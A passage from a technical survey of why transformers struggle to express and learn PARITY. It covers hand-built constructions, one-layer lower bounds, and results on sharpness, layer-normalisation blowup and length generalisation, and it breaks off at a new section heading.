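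In hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score, or on the first such position if several tie. This version is usually called leftmost-hard attention, as in the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), while average-hard attention averages over the tied positions. Hahn proved that leftmost-hard transformers with a fixed number of layers can't compute PARITY. The proof fixes a small fraction of the bits at values that draw the heads' weight away from almost all the other bits. After the proof repeats this for each layer, the output depends on a limited number of bits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some of the free bits therefore have no effect on the output, although flipping any of them changes the parity. The proof needs no assumption about the size of the parameters, but it doesn't apply to softmax attention.

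Chiang and Cholak (2022) pointed out in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that the argument about softmax applies just as well to FIRST, because flipping the first bit has to change the answer too. Yet transformers learn FIRST without much trouble. The argument also extends to MAJORITY, where a random string is typically about √n/2 flips from a tie, so the typical margin is at most of order 1/√n. The argument therefore can't explain why PARITY in particular is hard, since it also limits the margin for functions of low sensitivity.

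The dilution does occur in practice, however. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on FIRST with strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits. None reached perfect accuracy, and those trained on 10 bits did hardly better than guessing. Their attention on the first position was strong enough for short strings but too weak for long ones. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this completely for every training length. The same change slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences had more, raising the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

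### Two layers that look up the answer

Chiang and Cholak also wrote down a two-layer transformer that computes PARITY for strings of every length. It counts the ones, finds the position whose number equals that count, and tests whether the position is even or odd.

The string 01101, for example, has three ones. The network adds a start token in front, which gives T = 6 tokens at positions 0 to 5, and reads its final answer from the start token. The positional encoding of position i consists of i/T and a number that is +1 when i is even and −1 when i is odd.

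| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i/T | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Even or odd | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Share of ones, after the first attention step | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Marker, after the first feed-forward network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, one head gives every token equal weight. Because attention averages, the head produces k/T = 3/6 at every position rather than the count k = 3. It also averages a number that is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1/T.

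The feed-forward network then compares k/T with i/T at each position i. It computes max(0, k − i − 1), max(0, k − i) and max(0, k − i + 1), all divided by T, and combines them with the weights 1, −2 and 1. At position 3 the three numbers are 0, 0 and 1/6, which gives 1/6. At position 2 they are 0, 1/6 and 2/6, which gives −2/6 + 2/6 = 0. The result marks position k with the value 1/T and is zero everywhere else.

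The second layer has two heads, and the start token uses both to read the marker. One head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and a constant c > 0 sets how much the weights differ. With c = 1, the first head gives each odd position a weight of 0.294 and each even position 0.040, and the second head does the reverse. The first head returns 0.294 × 1/6 = 0.049 and the second returns 0.040 × 1/6 = 0.007. The output is the difference, 0.042, and a positive sign means an odd number of ones. If the fourth bit flips, the string becomes 01111, the marker moves to position 4, and the output becomes −0.042.

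For an even number of tokens the output has a simple formula,

± 2·tanh(c) / T²

with a plus sign if k is odd. When T is odd, the two heads have unequal numbers of positions to favour and the formula gets messier, but the sign is still right.

The positional encoding already holds the parity of every position, so the network doesn't compute whether 3 is odd and only has to look up the answer at the right position. The other half of the encoding, i/T, is needed because attention can supply only k/T, and the network must compare that with something on the same scale. This half is more questionable because it depends on the length of the input, whereas ordinary encodings depend only on the position. Position 3 has the value 0.5 in a sequence of six tokens and 0.003 in a sequence of a thousand.

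Chiang and Cholak's implementation does not need layer normalisation to get the answer right. Without it, the implementation had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but very low confidence. For the six tokens above, an output of 0.042 means a probability of 51%. With 1,000 tokens the output is about 0.0000015, which is well within Hahn's limit.

Normalisation can remove this weakness if its constant ε is zero. Chiang and Cholak's network stores every number together with its negative, so that their mean is zero and normalisation subtracts nothing. They add a layer that leaves only the output s, its negative −s, and zeros in the vector. Normalisation then stretches the vector to a standard size no matter how small s is, and the final weights can make the cross-entropy arbitrarily low. Hahn's theorem doesn't apply here because normalisation with ε = 0 isn't Lipschitz continuous.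 In practice ε is always positive, which limits the stretching. In their tests with a positive ε, the cross-entropy started lower but still climbed towards 1 bit as the strings got longer.

Normalisation also affects how large the parameters must be for a model to count. The construction never has to read k off as a number, because it compares two fractions at every position. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied a single softmax attention layer that does have to output the count, through a linear function whose result must round to the correct number for up to L tokens. They proved that the parameters must grow with L, at a rate that depends on the normalisation. For a model of fixed width, a tenfold increase in L requires parameter vectors about 10 times as long without normalisation, about 32 times as long with plain normalisation after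 attention, and about 5.6 times as long with normalisation that has learned scale factors.

### Removing the dependence on length

How much a construction may depend on the input length is partly a matter of convention. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) accept positional encodings that change with length. But they say these encodings should be easy to compute, because unrestricted encodings could contain the answers to problems that no algorithm can solve. Chiang and Cholak's i/T is easy to compute, but it is awkward for a language model because most positions don't have access to the full input length.

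Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on length by adding a third layer. Their parameters and positional encoding are the same for every length, and they use no layer normalisation. The main trick is to have attention compute functions of the length. If the encoding is f(1) at position 1 and i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1) at every later position i, the first n values add up to n·f(n), so their plain average is f(n). For f(n) = ln n, the first three values are 0, 1.386 and 1.910, and their average is 1.099, or ln 3.

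The first layer uses this trick to put ln n at every position. With ln n available, the second layer can take an average in which each one has weight 1 and each zero has weight α/n, where α is a small constant such as 1/100. All the zeros together now weigh less than α. The average comes out at about

1 − α/k + α/n

which lets the feed-forward network compare α/k with α/i at each position and compute a score that is highest exactly where i = k. The third layer multiplies these scores by a large number that depends on n, so that attention settles almost entirely on position k, and averages the numbers +1 and −1 that mark even and odd positions. The result is within 1/3 of the right one of the two. (A separate check handles strings with no ones.)

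On strings with at least one 1, this average stays well away from zero at any length, without normalisation, because the attention scores grow with n. Hahn's first premise therefore doesn't hold. The network as a whole still loses confidence on some strings, because its output is the larger of this average and the separate check's result, 1/(2n) − k/n. For a string with a single 1, the output is only −1/(2n). Kozachinskiy and Steifer also show only that a large enough multiplier exists, without bounding how fast it has to grow. The network works only in encoders, because every position has to attend to the whole string.

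The same two authors and a third dealt with both problems a year later in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026). Their four-layer network uses softmax attention without layer normalisation, and it works as either an encoder or a decoder. Its positional encoding depends only on the position and grows at most polynomially with it.

Their network first splits the string into a fixed, even number of parts. Each part keeps its own bits in place and has zeros elsewhere, except for one added 1 so that no part is all zeros. Each part then has relatively few ones, and because the number of parts is even, the added ones don't change the overall parity. For each part, the second layer computes a number γ between 5 and 10 that depends mostly on the count k, using nearly the same weighted average as before. In the third layer, attention gives position i a weight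 proportional to i to the power γ and averages i¹⁰. The average is about n¹⁰·(γ + 1)/(γ + 11), so tiny differences in γ become huge differences in the result. This lets the last layer score position k above every other position by a gap of order n⁶, then look up whether k is even, much as before. A final feed-forward network combines the parts.

The encoding is polynomially bounded but can be large, since it contains i¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000. Polynomial growth is still much easier to handle than unspecified growth, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues argue that it makes the network usable at practical lengths.

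Yang and colleagues give another two-layer construction, which works in decoders and needs only a start token instead of positional encodings. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, it relies on hard attention and on layer normalisation with ε = 0, neither of which suits ordinary gradient training. The hard attention must be the averaging kind, because Hahn's theorem rules out the leftmost kind.

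| Construction | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | softmax, encoder | changes with input length | only for confidence, with ε = 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard, decoder | start token only | needed, with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | softmax, encoder | same for all lengths, no limit on growth | none |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | softmax, encoder or decoder | same for all lengths, grows like a power of the position | none |

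### Why one layer is not enough

All of these networks have at least two layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute only functions whose average sensitivity is at most about √n, times some power of log n. PARITY has an average sensitivity of n, so such a transformer cannot compute it for long enough strings.

The proof relies on how little a single layer can mix its inputs. Only the attention at the last position matters, since nothing later uses the other positions' results. If we fix the last bit, the only bit that affects the score of position i is xᵢ. The position's unnormalised weight is therefore one of two numbers, u for a 0 and v for a 1, which we can write as u + (v − u)·xᵢ. The sum of these weights over all positions is linear in the bits, and each number a head outputs is one linear expression divided by another.

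The rest of the network consists of additions, multiplications by constants and choices of the form "if negative, replace with zero". Kozachinskiy and colleagues write all of it as one logical formula about real numbers, whose size doesn't depend on n. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg turns this formula into a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree in the input bits. The answer can change only when one of these polynomials changes sign. Daniel Kane had already proved that the sign of a polynomial of fixed degree has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, and combining a fixed number of such signs can't give a much higher average sensitivity.

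The limit is nearly exact, because one head can compute majority by averaging the bits and comparing the result with a threshold of about one half. This function has an average sensitivity of about 0.8√n.

The theorem allows any positional encoding, including one that changes with length, and unlimited numerical precision. It requires the width, the number of heads and the feed-forward network to stay fixed as n grows. Without that requirement, one layer can compute parity, because attention can supply k/n and a large enough feed-forward network can alternate its answer across the n + 1 possible counts. The model in the proof has no layer normalisation, but the same kind of formula can express square roots and division, so the result probably still holds with it. However, the hidden constants are large, and the theorem gives no particular length at which a given one-layer network must fail.

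Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, obtained an explicit bound for a slightly different model. The network adds up the results of h heads and applies a read-out function to the sum. The read-out is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p. If the sign of the output gives the right parity for every string, then

h · p ≥ n/4

With a linear read-out (p = 1), 100 bits need at least 25 heads, and making the vectors wider doesn't help.

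For the proof, Hsu writes each head as a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2, one more than before because the last bit now varies too. Putting h such ratios over a common denominator gives degree 2h, and the read-out raises this to 2hp. By a theorem of Paturi and Saks, if the sign of a ratio P/Q matches PARITY on all strings, the degrees of P and Q must add up to at least n. So one of them has degree at least n/2, which gives 2hp ≥ n/2.

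The theorem of Paturi and Saks has a short proof. P/Q has the same sign as the product P·Q, so we can work with a single polynomial. If its degree is below n, every term leaves out at least one bit. Suppose we add a term's values over all strings with an even number of ones and subtract its values over the rest. The values for strings that differ only in the missing bit cancel in pairs, so the total is zero for every term and hence for the whole polynomial. But if the polynomial is positive on all strings with an odd number of ones and never positive on the rest, the total must be negative, so the degree must be at least n.

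Real transformers use feed-forward networks instead of ratios of polynomials. The note also extends the result to these networks by approximating them with such ratios, an extension GPT-5.5 derived at Hsu's prompting. For a network of width m and fixed depth ℓ, h·m^ℓ must be at least n divided by a power of log n, provided that the weights and head outputs stay within fixed bounds and the margin shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n.

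For attention with no feed-forward network at all, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, found the exact number. One layer with a linear read-out needs n heads for the parity of n bits, and n heads are enough. Their lower bound uses the same cancellation, applied directly to the heads. The case of one head and two bits shows how it works. The output is a fraction with a positive denominator, so its sign is that of the numerator F, which is a constant plus a term for each bit. Any such sum satisfies

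F(00) + F(11) = F(01) + F(10)

If positive values stand for even and negative ones for odd, the left side can't be negative but the right side must be, so one head can't compute parity. With h heads, clearing the denominators gives products of h factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. On h + 1 bits, no product depends on every bit, so each one cancels out.

To show that n heads suffice, Rajaraman and colleagues set up head j so that its denominator is k + j, where k is again the number of ones, and its numerator is a linear function of k. Adding n such fractions gives enough freedom to make the sum change sign at every step from k = 0 to k = n. For two bits, for example, the heads can contribute

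(k + 4.75)/(k + 1) − 8.75/(k + 2)

which is 0.375 for k = 0, −0.042 for k = 1 and 0.0625 for k = 2.

The lower bound holds for vectors of any width and unlimited precision, but not once a feed-forward network follows the attention. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that most Boolean functions on n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads or more. PARITY has the highest possible sensitivity but needs only n heads, so even within a single layer, high sensitivity doesn't always mean that a function needs many heads.

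Two layers can therefore express PARITY at every length, though one layer of fixed size can't. When deeper transformers fail, the cause is most likely training. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, and the same positional encodings, as their construction. They also tried many other settings, and none of the models learned PARITY.

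## Why training rarely finds sensitive functions

Chiang and Cholak wrote down transformer parameters that compute PARITY, but training never found them. Hahn and Rofin attribute this to the fragility of such parameters. They prove that on long strings a transformer can compute a very sensitive function only if its weights are large or its layer normalisation magnifies tiny differences. A slight change to the parameters destroys the magnification, so the settings that compute PARITY are isolated among settings that compute much less sensitive functions.

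### Large weights or a large blowup

Layer normalisation scales each vector by 1/√(σ² + ε). For each layer, Hahn and Rofin add 1 to this factor and take the largest value over all positions. The product of these values over all layers is the layer-norm blowup for a string x, written Blowup(x).

For a transformer with H heads per layer that computes the function f, their first main result is

C · (average of Blowup(x)² over all strings) ≥ asₙ(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

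The constant C measures the size of the parameters. It multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices and grows exponentially with the attention weights of every layer after the first. The term H/n is negligible for long strings. If the rest of the right side grows with the length, C or the blowup must grow too.

| Function | asₙ(f) / √(n log n) at n = 100 | at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4.7 | 33 |
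| MAJORITY | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| FIRST | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| MEAN | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 |

Only PARITY needs more and more of one or the other. The networks that Kozachinskiy and colleagues built without layer normalisation use large parameters, with positional encodings that grow with the position.

The first layer's attention scores don't count towards C. In that layer, the score that one position gives another depends only on their bits and places. Zeros and ones are both common in a random string, so a single flip rarely redirects much attention. Hahn and Rofin prove that the total effect of all n flips on one position's attention weights grows only like log n, however large the scores are. Unlike Hahn's earlier argument, their bound therefore allows for FIRST, which a network can compute at every length if its first-layer scores grow with log n.

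Some strings are exceptions to the bound. For example, a first layer can detect whether a string contains any 1 by giving every 1 a very high attention score. On the all-zero string, flipping any bit then draws almost all the attention to that bit. Such strings are rare, and the bound holds for all but a fraction H/n² of all strings.

For MAJORITY, the average blowup can stay bounded, but a stricter version of the result applies to individual strings. When a string's ones and zeros are nearly tied, about half of the single-bit flips change its label, and the blowup at that string or its neighbours must grow roughly like the fourth root of n. The squared blowup then grows like √n, while the share of nearly tied strings shrinks like 1/√n, so the average stays about constant. A network that computes MAJORITY also has to magnify small differences, but only for these few strings.

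At practical lengths, the inequality doesn't restrict anything. In the networks that Hahn and Rofin trained, the fixed factors in C alone multiply to about 170,000. The right side for PARITY on 30 bits is about 3, so every such network satisfies the inequality whatever its weights and blowup are. For networks of this size, the inequality starts to matter only when the strings have close to a trillion bits. Experiments on short strings can therefore test whether real networks follow the same trend, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

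### Why small changes break the network

Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness by changing all the parameters θ at once, except the positional encodings, by a random vector Δ of length ρ:

sharpness = average over x and Δ of ( output with θ + Δ − output with θ )²

Their second main result applies to networks whose width d is more than 12 times the number of layers L. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, sharpness on very long strings is at least

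(limit of asₙ(f)/n) − L · (a term that shrinks exponentially with d)

For PARITY, asₙ(f)/n is 1 at every length. The sharpness would be 1 if the changed network returned 0 for every string, so the change removes all information about the answer. For a function that assigns labels by coin toss, the limit is 1/2. For MAJORITY and FIRST, asₙ(f)/n goes to zero, so the theorem sets no lower limit on their sharpness.

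The theorem holds for any ρ, however small, if the strings are long enough. For strings of a fixed length, a small enough change to the parameters of a working network does no harm, because the output varies continuously with them. The largest harmless change shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer.

A random change to the parameters can erase the difference between two strings. Suppose that two strings that differ by one bit have the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001), which layer normalisation with ε = 0 turns into (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a random parameter change adds 0.02 to the first entry of each vector and −0.01 to the second, the vectors become (0.021, −0.011) and (0.019, −0.009). Subtracting the means leaves (0.016, −0.016) and (0.014, −0.014), and normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the two strings can no longer be distinguished.

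The random change preserves the blowup only if it leaves the spread of the entries tiny. With two entries, this requires one difference to be close to zero. With d entries, d − 1 independent quantities must all be close to zero at once, so the probability that the spread stays below a small number r falls like r^(d−1). The random change therefore almost never preserves a large blowup in a wide network.

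Depth works in the other direction, because L layers can share the blowup between them and each then needs only a moderate factor. Hahn and Rofin show that after a random change the sensitivity at almost every string is at most about

n^(1/2 + 6L/d)

times a constant and a power of log n. For long strings this is far below n if 6L/d is less than 1/2, which is where the condition d > 12L comes from. A network with two layers and a width of 128 gets an exponent of 0.59. Typical language models also meet the condition: LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and needs only more than 384.

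The last step of the proof decomposes the functions into subset parities. PARITY has all its weight on the set of all n positions, while a function with sensitivity far below n has little weight on large subsets. The drop in sensitivity therefore forces a large change in the output.

Hahn and Rofin also use average sensitivity to explain why an easy recipe doesn't make a function easy to learn. For example, there is an easy recipe for telling whether a string has an odd number of ones. A one is "late" if more than half of all the ones in the string stand at or before its place, and the number of ones is odd exactly when more than half of them are late. In 01101, the second and third of the three ones are late, which is a majority, so the number of ones is odd. In 01111, only the third and fourth of the four ones are late, which is exactly half, so the number is even.

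This computes PARITY by putting one majority vote inside another. Transformers easily learn to take a majority and to compare positions, but they have great trouble learning the combination. Each vote has an average sensitivity of order √n, and their product is of order n. Measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest program would not capture this.

### What trained networks look like

To test these predictions, Hahn and Rofin trained encoders with two layers, two heads and a width of 128. Each network learned PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST or MEAN from random strings of one length between 4 and 30. They trained ten random initialisations for each combination of function and length, and discarded runs whose mean squared error stayed above 0.001. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters and recorded the average squared change in the output.

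| Function | Rise in sharpness per extra bit | Correlation between length and sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

Only PARITY became much sharper as the strings got longer. At about 30 bits its sharpness reached 1, the theorem's lower limit for infinitely long strings. The sharpness of MAJORITY also rose with length, with a slope 28 times smaller but clearly above zero. On much longer strings, the sharpness of MAJORITY kept rising, while that of FIRST and MEAN barely changed. For those runs, Hahn and Rofin saved computing time by using a width of 4, which is too narrow for the theorem to apply. They couldn't train PARITY at such lengths.

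These figures exclude the failures, so they don't show how often training fails. They do show that a small transformer can learn PARITY on up to 30 bits with enough data. A run with the standard settings used about 10 million random strings, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose transformers failed on 40 bits, used 30,000.

Hahn and Rofin also varied the learning rate and the weight decay, which pushes the parameters towards zero during training. For all four functions, networks with smaller parameters had a larger layer-norm blowup. PARITY networks resembled the others at 5 bits, but needed larger parameters and more blowup as the length rose to 20 bits. The other functions showed little dependence on length. This pattern agrees with the first theorem, although the theorem doesn't yet require it at these lengths.

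They also tracked sharpness during training on 25-bit PARITY, averaging over 39 runs that converged. Sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. That alone is weak evidence for a steep minimum, because learning any function might produce some jump. A network that hasn't learned PARITY minimizes its squared error by giving every string the same intermediate output, which changes only a little when noise is added to the parameters.

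After the jump, sharpness fell again but levelled off well above zero, and at 100,000 steps it was still far higher than the level that networks learning less sensitive functions reach quickly. The blowup had risen slightly but abruptly as the network learned the function. Weight decay then shrank the parameters, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate, as expected from the trade-off between parameter size and blowup.

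In the last experiment, Hahn and Rofin created ten random functions on 10-bit strings. For each function, they drew ten training sets at each of three sizes (128, 256 and 512 strings). They trained a transformer on each set and then had it label all 1,024 possible strings. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the original random ones, especially with the smallest training sets, which left the most labels for the transformer to guess.

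To compare sharpness fairly, researchers trained new transformers on all 1,024 labels, some from the original function and some from the function the first transformer had produced. The networks trained on the first transformer's function had lower sharpness. This is consistent with the idea that training tends to find flat minima and that flat minima are associated with low sensitivity. It doesn't prove that flatness is why the first transformer learned the function it did, because the experiment didn't vary flatness while keeping everything else the same.

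### How much of the parameter space is left

Hahn and Rofin's second theorem covers parameter settings near a single one. Kövér and colleagues instead ask which functions a transformer computes when its parameters are drawn at random from the whole parameter space, which they assume is bounded. They count a network as computing a function only if its output is at least ξ for one answer and at most −ξ for the other, for some fixed margin ξ > 0. This excludes networks that answer correctly but with confidence that vanishes as the strings get longer.

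These results depend on ε, the small constant in layer normalisation. If ε is above zero, Hahn's limit of K/n on the effect of a flip also holds for networks with layer normalisation, and the same K applies to every parameter setting. Once n exceeds K/(2ξ), no parameter setting can therefore compute a function with the required margin unless that function gives every string the same answer.

Kövér and colleagues also prove that the number of different functions one architecture can compute has a limit that doesn't depend on the input length n. If two parameter settings compute different functions, their outputs must differ by at least 2ξ on some string. The output can change only at a limited rate as the parameters change, so the two settings must also be at least a certain distance apart. The parameter space is bounded, so it can contain only finitely many settings that far apart. By contrast,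 there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions on n bits. These limits apply to practical networks, which all have ε above zero, but they are so loose that we can learn little from them about strings of a few hundred bits.

With ε = 0, the blowup has no upper limit and some settings do compute PARITY at every length. Kövér and colleagues show that these are exceptional by looking at strings with a sensitivity of 0, where no single flip changes the answer. They prove that with probability 1, a transformer with random parameters has at least

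n^((d − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings for all sufficiently large n. A function with fewer strings of this kind than the threshold is therefore out of reach for almost every parameter setting once n is large. The exponent is positive only if d is greater than 10L + 1, a condition much like Hahn and Rofin's.

The proof starts with one fixed string of length n. The network can react strongly to a flip in this string only if some vector has a tiny spread just before normalisation. This happens in a small part of the parameter space, which shrinks like a power of 1/n. For all other parameters, every flip changes the output by less than the margin on long strings, so the string has sensitivity 0. The probability of failure for one string is small enough that the argument can cover a polynomial number of strings at once, but not all 2ⁿ, which is why the threshold is a power of n. The researchers' experiments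 suggest that the true threshold may be exponential in random networks.

| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Prediction for very long strings | Training on 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | none | almost every setting fails | not learned |
| FIRST | none | almost every setting fails | learned perfectly |
| MAJORITY | about 84% of strings at n = 100, and a growing share after that | no prediction | learned perfectly |

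Like PARITY, parities over any fixed number of positions have no strings of sensitivity 0. Majorities over three or more positions have many, because when all those positions agree, flipping one doesn't change the majority. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that MAJORITY, unlike PARITY, has a region of positive volume in parameter space.

The parameter settings that compute PARITY at all lengths form a set of measure zero. This set has zero volume, just as a line in a plane has zero area even though it contains infinitely many points. At a particular length, the volume can still be positive. If a setting computes PARITY on 20 bits with a margin to spare, slightly different settings do too, and together they fill a region of positive volume.

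The theorem also applies only to long enough strings. For a network with two layers and a width of 128, the exponent is 26.75, so at n = 100 the formula gives about 10⁵³ strings, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The theorem can't hold for such a network until the strings have at least 206 bits, and it may need much longer ones.

Experiments show the same tendency on strings of only 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues sampled transformers with two to six layers, 500 for each of four common ways of choosing initial parameters, and measured their sensitivity on random strings of that length. In all four cases, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. These networks used a small positive ε, for which the theory predicts constant functions on long enough strings. The measurements are therefore evidence of low sensitivity at initialisation, but they do not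 test the theorem for ε = 0.

### Whether the bias is only a matter of counting

Random transformers might compute functions of low sensitivity simply because most functions have low sensitivity. In that case, functions chosen at random would usually have low sensitivity too, and the transformer architecture would not be the cause.

Kövér and colleagues compare random transformers with functions that label every string by coin toss. In a coin-toss function, a string has sensitivity 0 if all n neighbours share its label, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With 2ⁿ strings, the expected number of such strings is exactly 1. For long strings the number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of these functions have no string of sensitivity 0. A random transformer has such strings with probability 1, and their number grows as a power of n, so the difference must come from the architecture.

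The premise of the objection is also wrong. Take any function on n bits and reverse its output for every string with an odd number of ones. If two strings differ in one bit, exactly one of them has an odd number of ones, so the reversal changes whether their outputs match. A string that had sensitivity s now has sensitivity n − s. This pairs each function of average sensitivity a with one of average sensitivity n − a, so there are exactly as many highly sensitive functions as functions of low sensitivity. Most functions have average sensitivity close to n/2.

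### FIRST as a test of the theory

FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1, yet Kövér and colleagues' theorem puts it in the same class as PARITY. Every transformer they trained on FIRST learned it perfectly at 100 bits and had the correct sensitivity of 1 at the tested strings.

The two facts are compatible because the theorem concerns very long strings and a single parameter setting for all of them. The errors that Chiang and Cholak's networks made on FIRST at 1,000 bits are also consistent with the theorem. It doesn't rule out their remedy of multiplying attention scores by log n, because scores that grow with string length fall outside the bounded parameter space.

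A criterion based only on strings of sensitivity 0 doesn't distinguish FIRST from PARITY, though in practice FIRST is among the easiest functions for a transformer and PARITY among the hardest. Average sensitivity does distinguish them. It is 1 for FIRST and n for PARITY, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem predicts sharp minima only for PARITY. Average sensitivity is the better guide to which functions are hard at practical lengths, while the count of strings with sensitivity 0 is more useful for identifying functions that transformers must eventually fail on as inputs get longer.

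### From the landscape to training

Neither theorem describes training itself. Both concern the set of possible parameter settings and leave open which path gradient descent takes through it.

Kövér and colleagues offer a Bayesian argument to bridge the gap. If training worked like the random search that Bhattamishra and colleagues imagined, it would only select from the random networks, so a set with no volume at the start would still have none afterwards. Real training can reach such a set. In linear regression, for instance, the best weights may be a single point, and gradient descent still converges to it.

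In linear regression, however, an approximate solution is enough, because weights close to the best ones give predictions close to the best ones. For PARITY on very long strings, almost no weight settings work, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that settings close to the working ones typically do no better than random guessing.

The sharpness argument also assumes that training tends to find flat minima. Some theory and evidence support this, but the connection between flatness and performance on new data is less clear. Sharpness depends, too, on which parameters a network uses to represent a function. The formula a·b·x gives the same outputs for a = b = 1 as for a = 100 and b = 0.01, but adding 0.02 to b changes the output by 0.02x in the first case and by 2x in the second. This kind of rescaling can't remove the sharpness of PARITY solutions in the limit of long inputs, because Hahn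 and Rofin's lower bound applies to every fixed parameter setting that computes PARITY. It can still affect sharpness comparisons between trained networks at short lengths.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, consider sharpness together with the size of the parameters, because a rescaling that reduces one often increases the other. They study functions that are sums of ω subset parities, each over D positions. They build a transformer for such functions by hand and show that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to ω·D³. From this they derive an upper limit on the error on new data for any network that fits the training data, is no sharper than the hand-built one, and has parameters no larger in size.

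To check that assumption, they trained small transformers without layer normalisation on 8,192 examples of functions with D from 1 to 5. Sharpness and total parameter size were both about a hundred times smaller in the trained networks than in the hand-built ones. Sharpness rose with D. The networks for D = 5 took many times longer to train than the others, and they couldn't get any to converge for larger D. Since D is proportional to average sensitivity for these functions, the result suggests that sensitive functions are harder to learn even without the blowup that Hahn and Rofin's proof relies on. The theoretical bound is weaker evidence for this, because an upper bound on the error can grow with D without the error itself growing.

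The clearest evidence about training itself comes from experiments by Peters and colleagues on noisy data. Their transformers learned a less sensitive function than the true one, although both fit the data about equally well, and rewarding sensitivity in the loss could undo this. Neither theorem predicts at what length, or after how many training steps, a given network will fail. A full explanation would need a result about gradient descent, which Hahn and Rofin list as an open problem.

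### Longer strings and decoders

Recurrent networks that learn PARITY on short strings usually get it right on longer ones too, but transformers usually fail on longer strings even if they have learned the short ones perfectly. Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives a reason for this failure of length generalisation.

Suppose training ends with parameters very close to values that compute PARITY at every length. Training on 25-bit strings does not push the parameters to be more precise than that length requires. Longer strings need more precision, so unless training reaches those values exactly, the remaining error makes the answers wrong beyond some length. The theorem predicts no such problem for functions like MAJORITY, and transformers do learn to compute MAJORITY on longer strings than they were trained on.

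This reasoning covers only encoders, where attention dilutes a flip at every position. In a decoder, the third position attends to only three tokens, so a flip in one of them can change its vector a lot, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin do not settle whether decoders face different limits. The question does not arise for one-layer networks, because a decoder's last position attends to every token.

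A different line of research does cover decoders. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language that imitates the operations of a transformer and restricts the use of positions. They used the conjecture to find the first version of the parity task on which transformers trained from scratch generalised well to longer strings.

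Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised form of training. For each n, the procedure considers all decoders that give the right answers on inputs up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly as simple as possible. Simplicity here includes few layers and heads, small weights, low precision and little attention between distant positions. They prove that, for large enough n, the chosen decoder also gives the right answers up to length n exactly if one idealised transformer can compute the function at all lengths with periodic and local positional information. Periodic information includes whether a position is odd or even, and local information includes whether two positions are neighbours.

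Chiang and Cholak's PARITY network needs more than periodic and local information about positions. Its marker for odd and even positions is periodic, but it also has to find the position whose number equals the count of ones, which may be anywhere in the string. Huang and colleagues show that no program in C-RASP, a language based on counting, can compute PARITY using only periodic and local information about positions.

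Every function with a program in this restricted C-RASP is guaranteed to generalise under the idealised procedure, but the researchers haven't proved that every function that generalises has such a program. PARITY has none, so it lacks the guarantee, but this doesn't prove that decoders must fail on it. The procedure also selects the simplest network directly, which gradient descent may not do. Still, Huang and colleagues' predictions matched the successes and failures of trained transformers on a range of tasks. They attribute the failure on longer strings to the use of positions, whereas Hahn and Rofin attribute it to the precision of the parameters, and both could contribute in the same network.

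## Other explanations of the same difficulty

PARITY has the highest possible sensitivity, and transformers have trouble learning it. But sensitivity need not be the cause, because PARITY is extreme in other ways too. It has the highest possible degree, its output depends on every position, and it is uncorrelated with the parity of any smaller subset of positions. Researchers have built separate explanations on these properties. These explanations differ in which other functions they imply should be hard, so experiments can test them against each other.

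### Gradients that hardly depend on the answer

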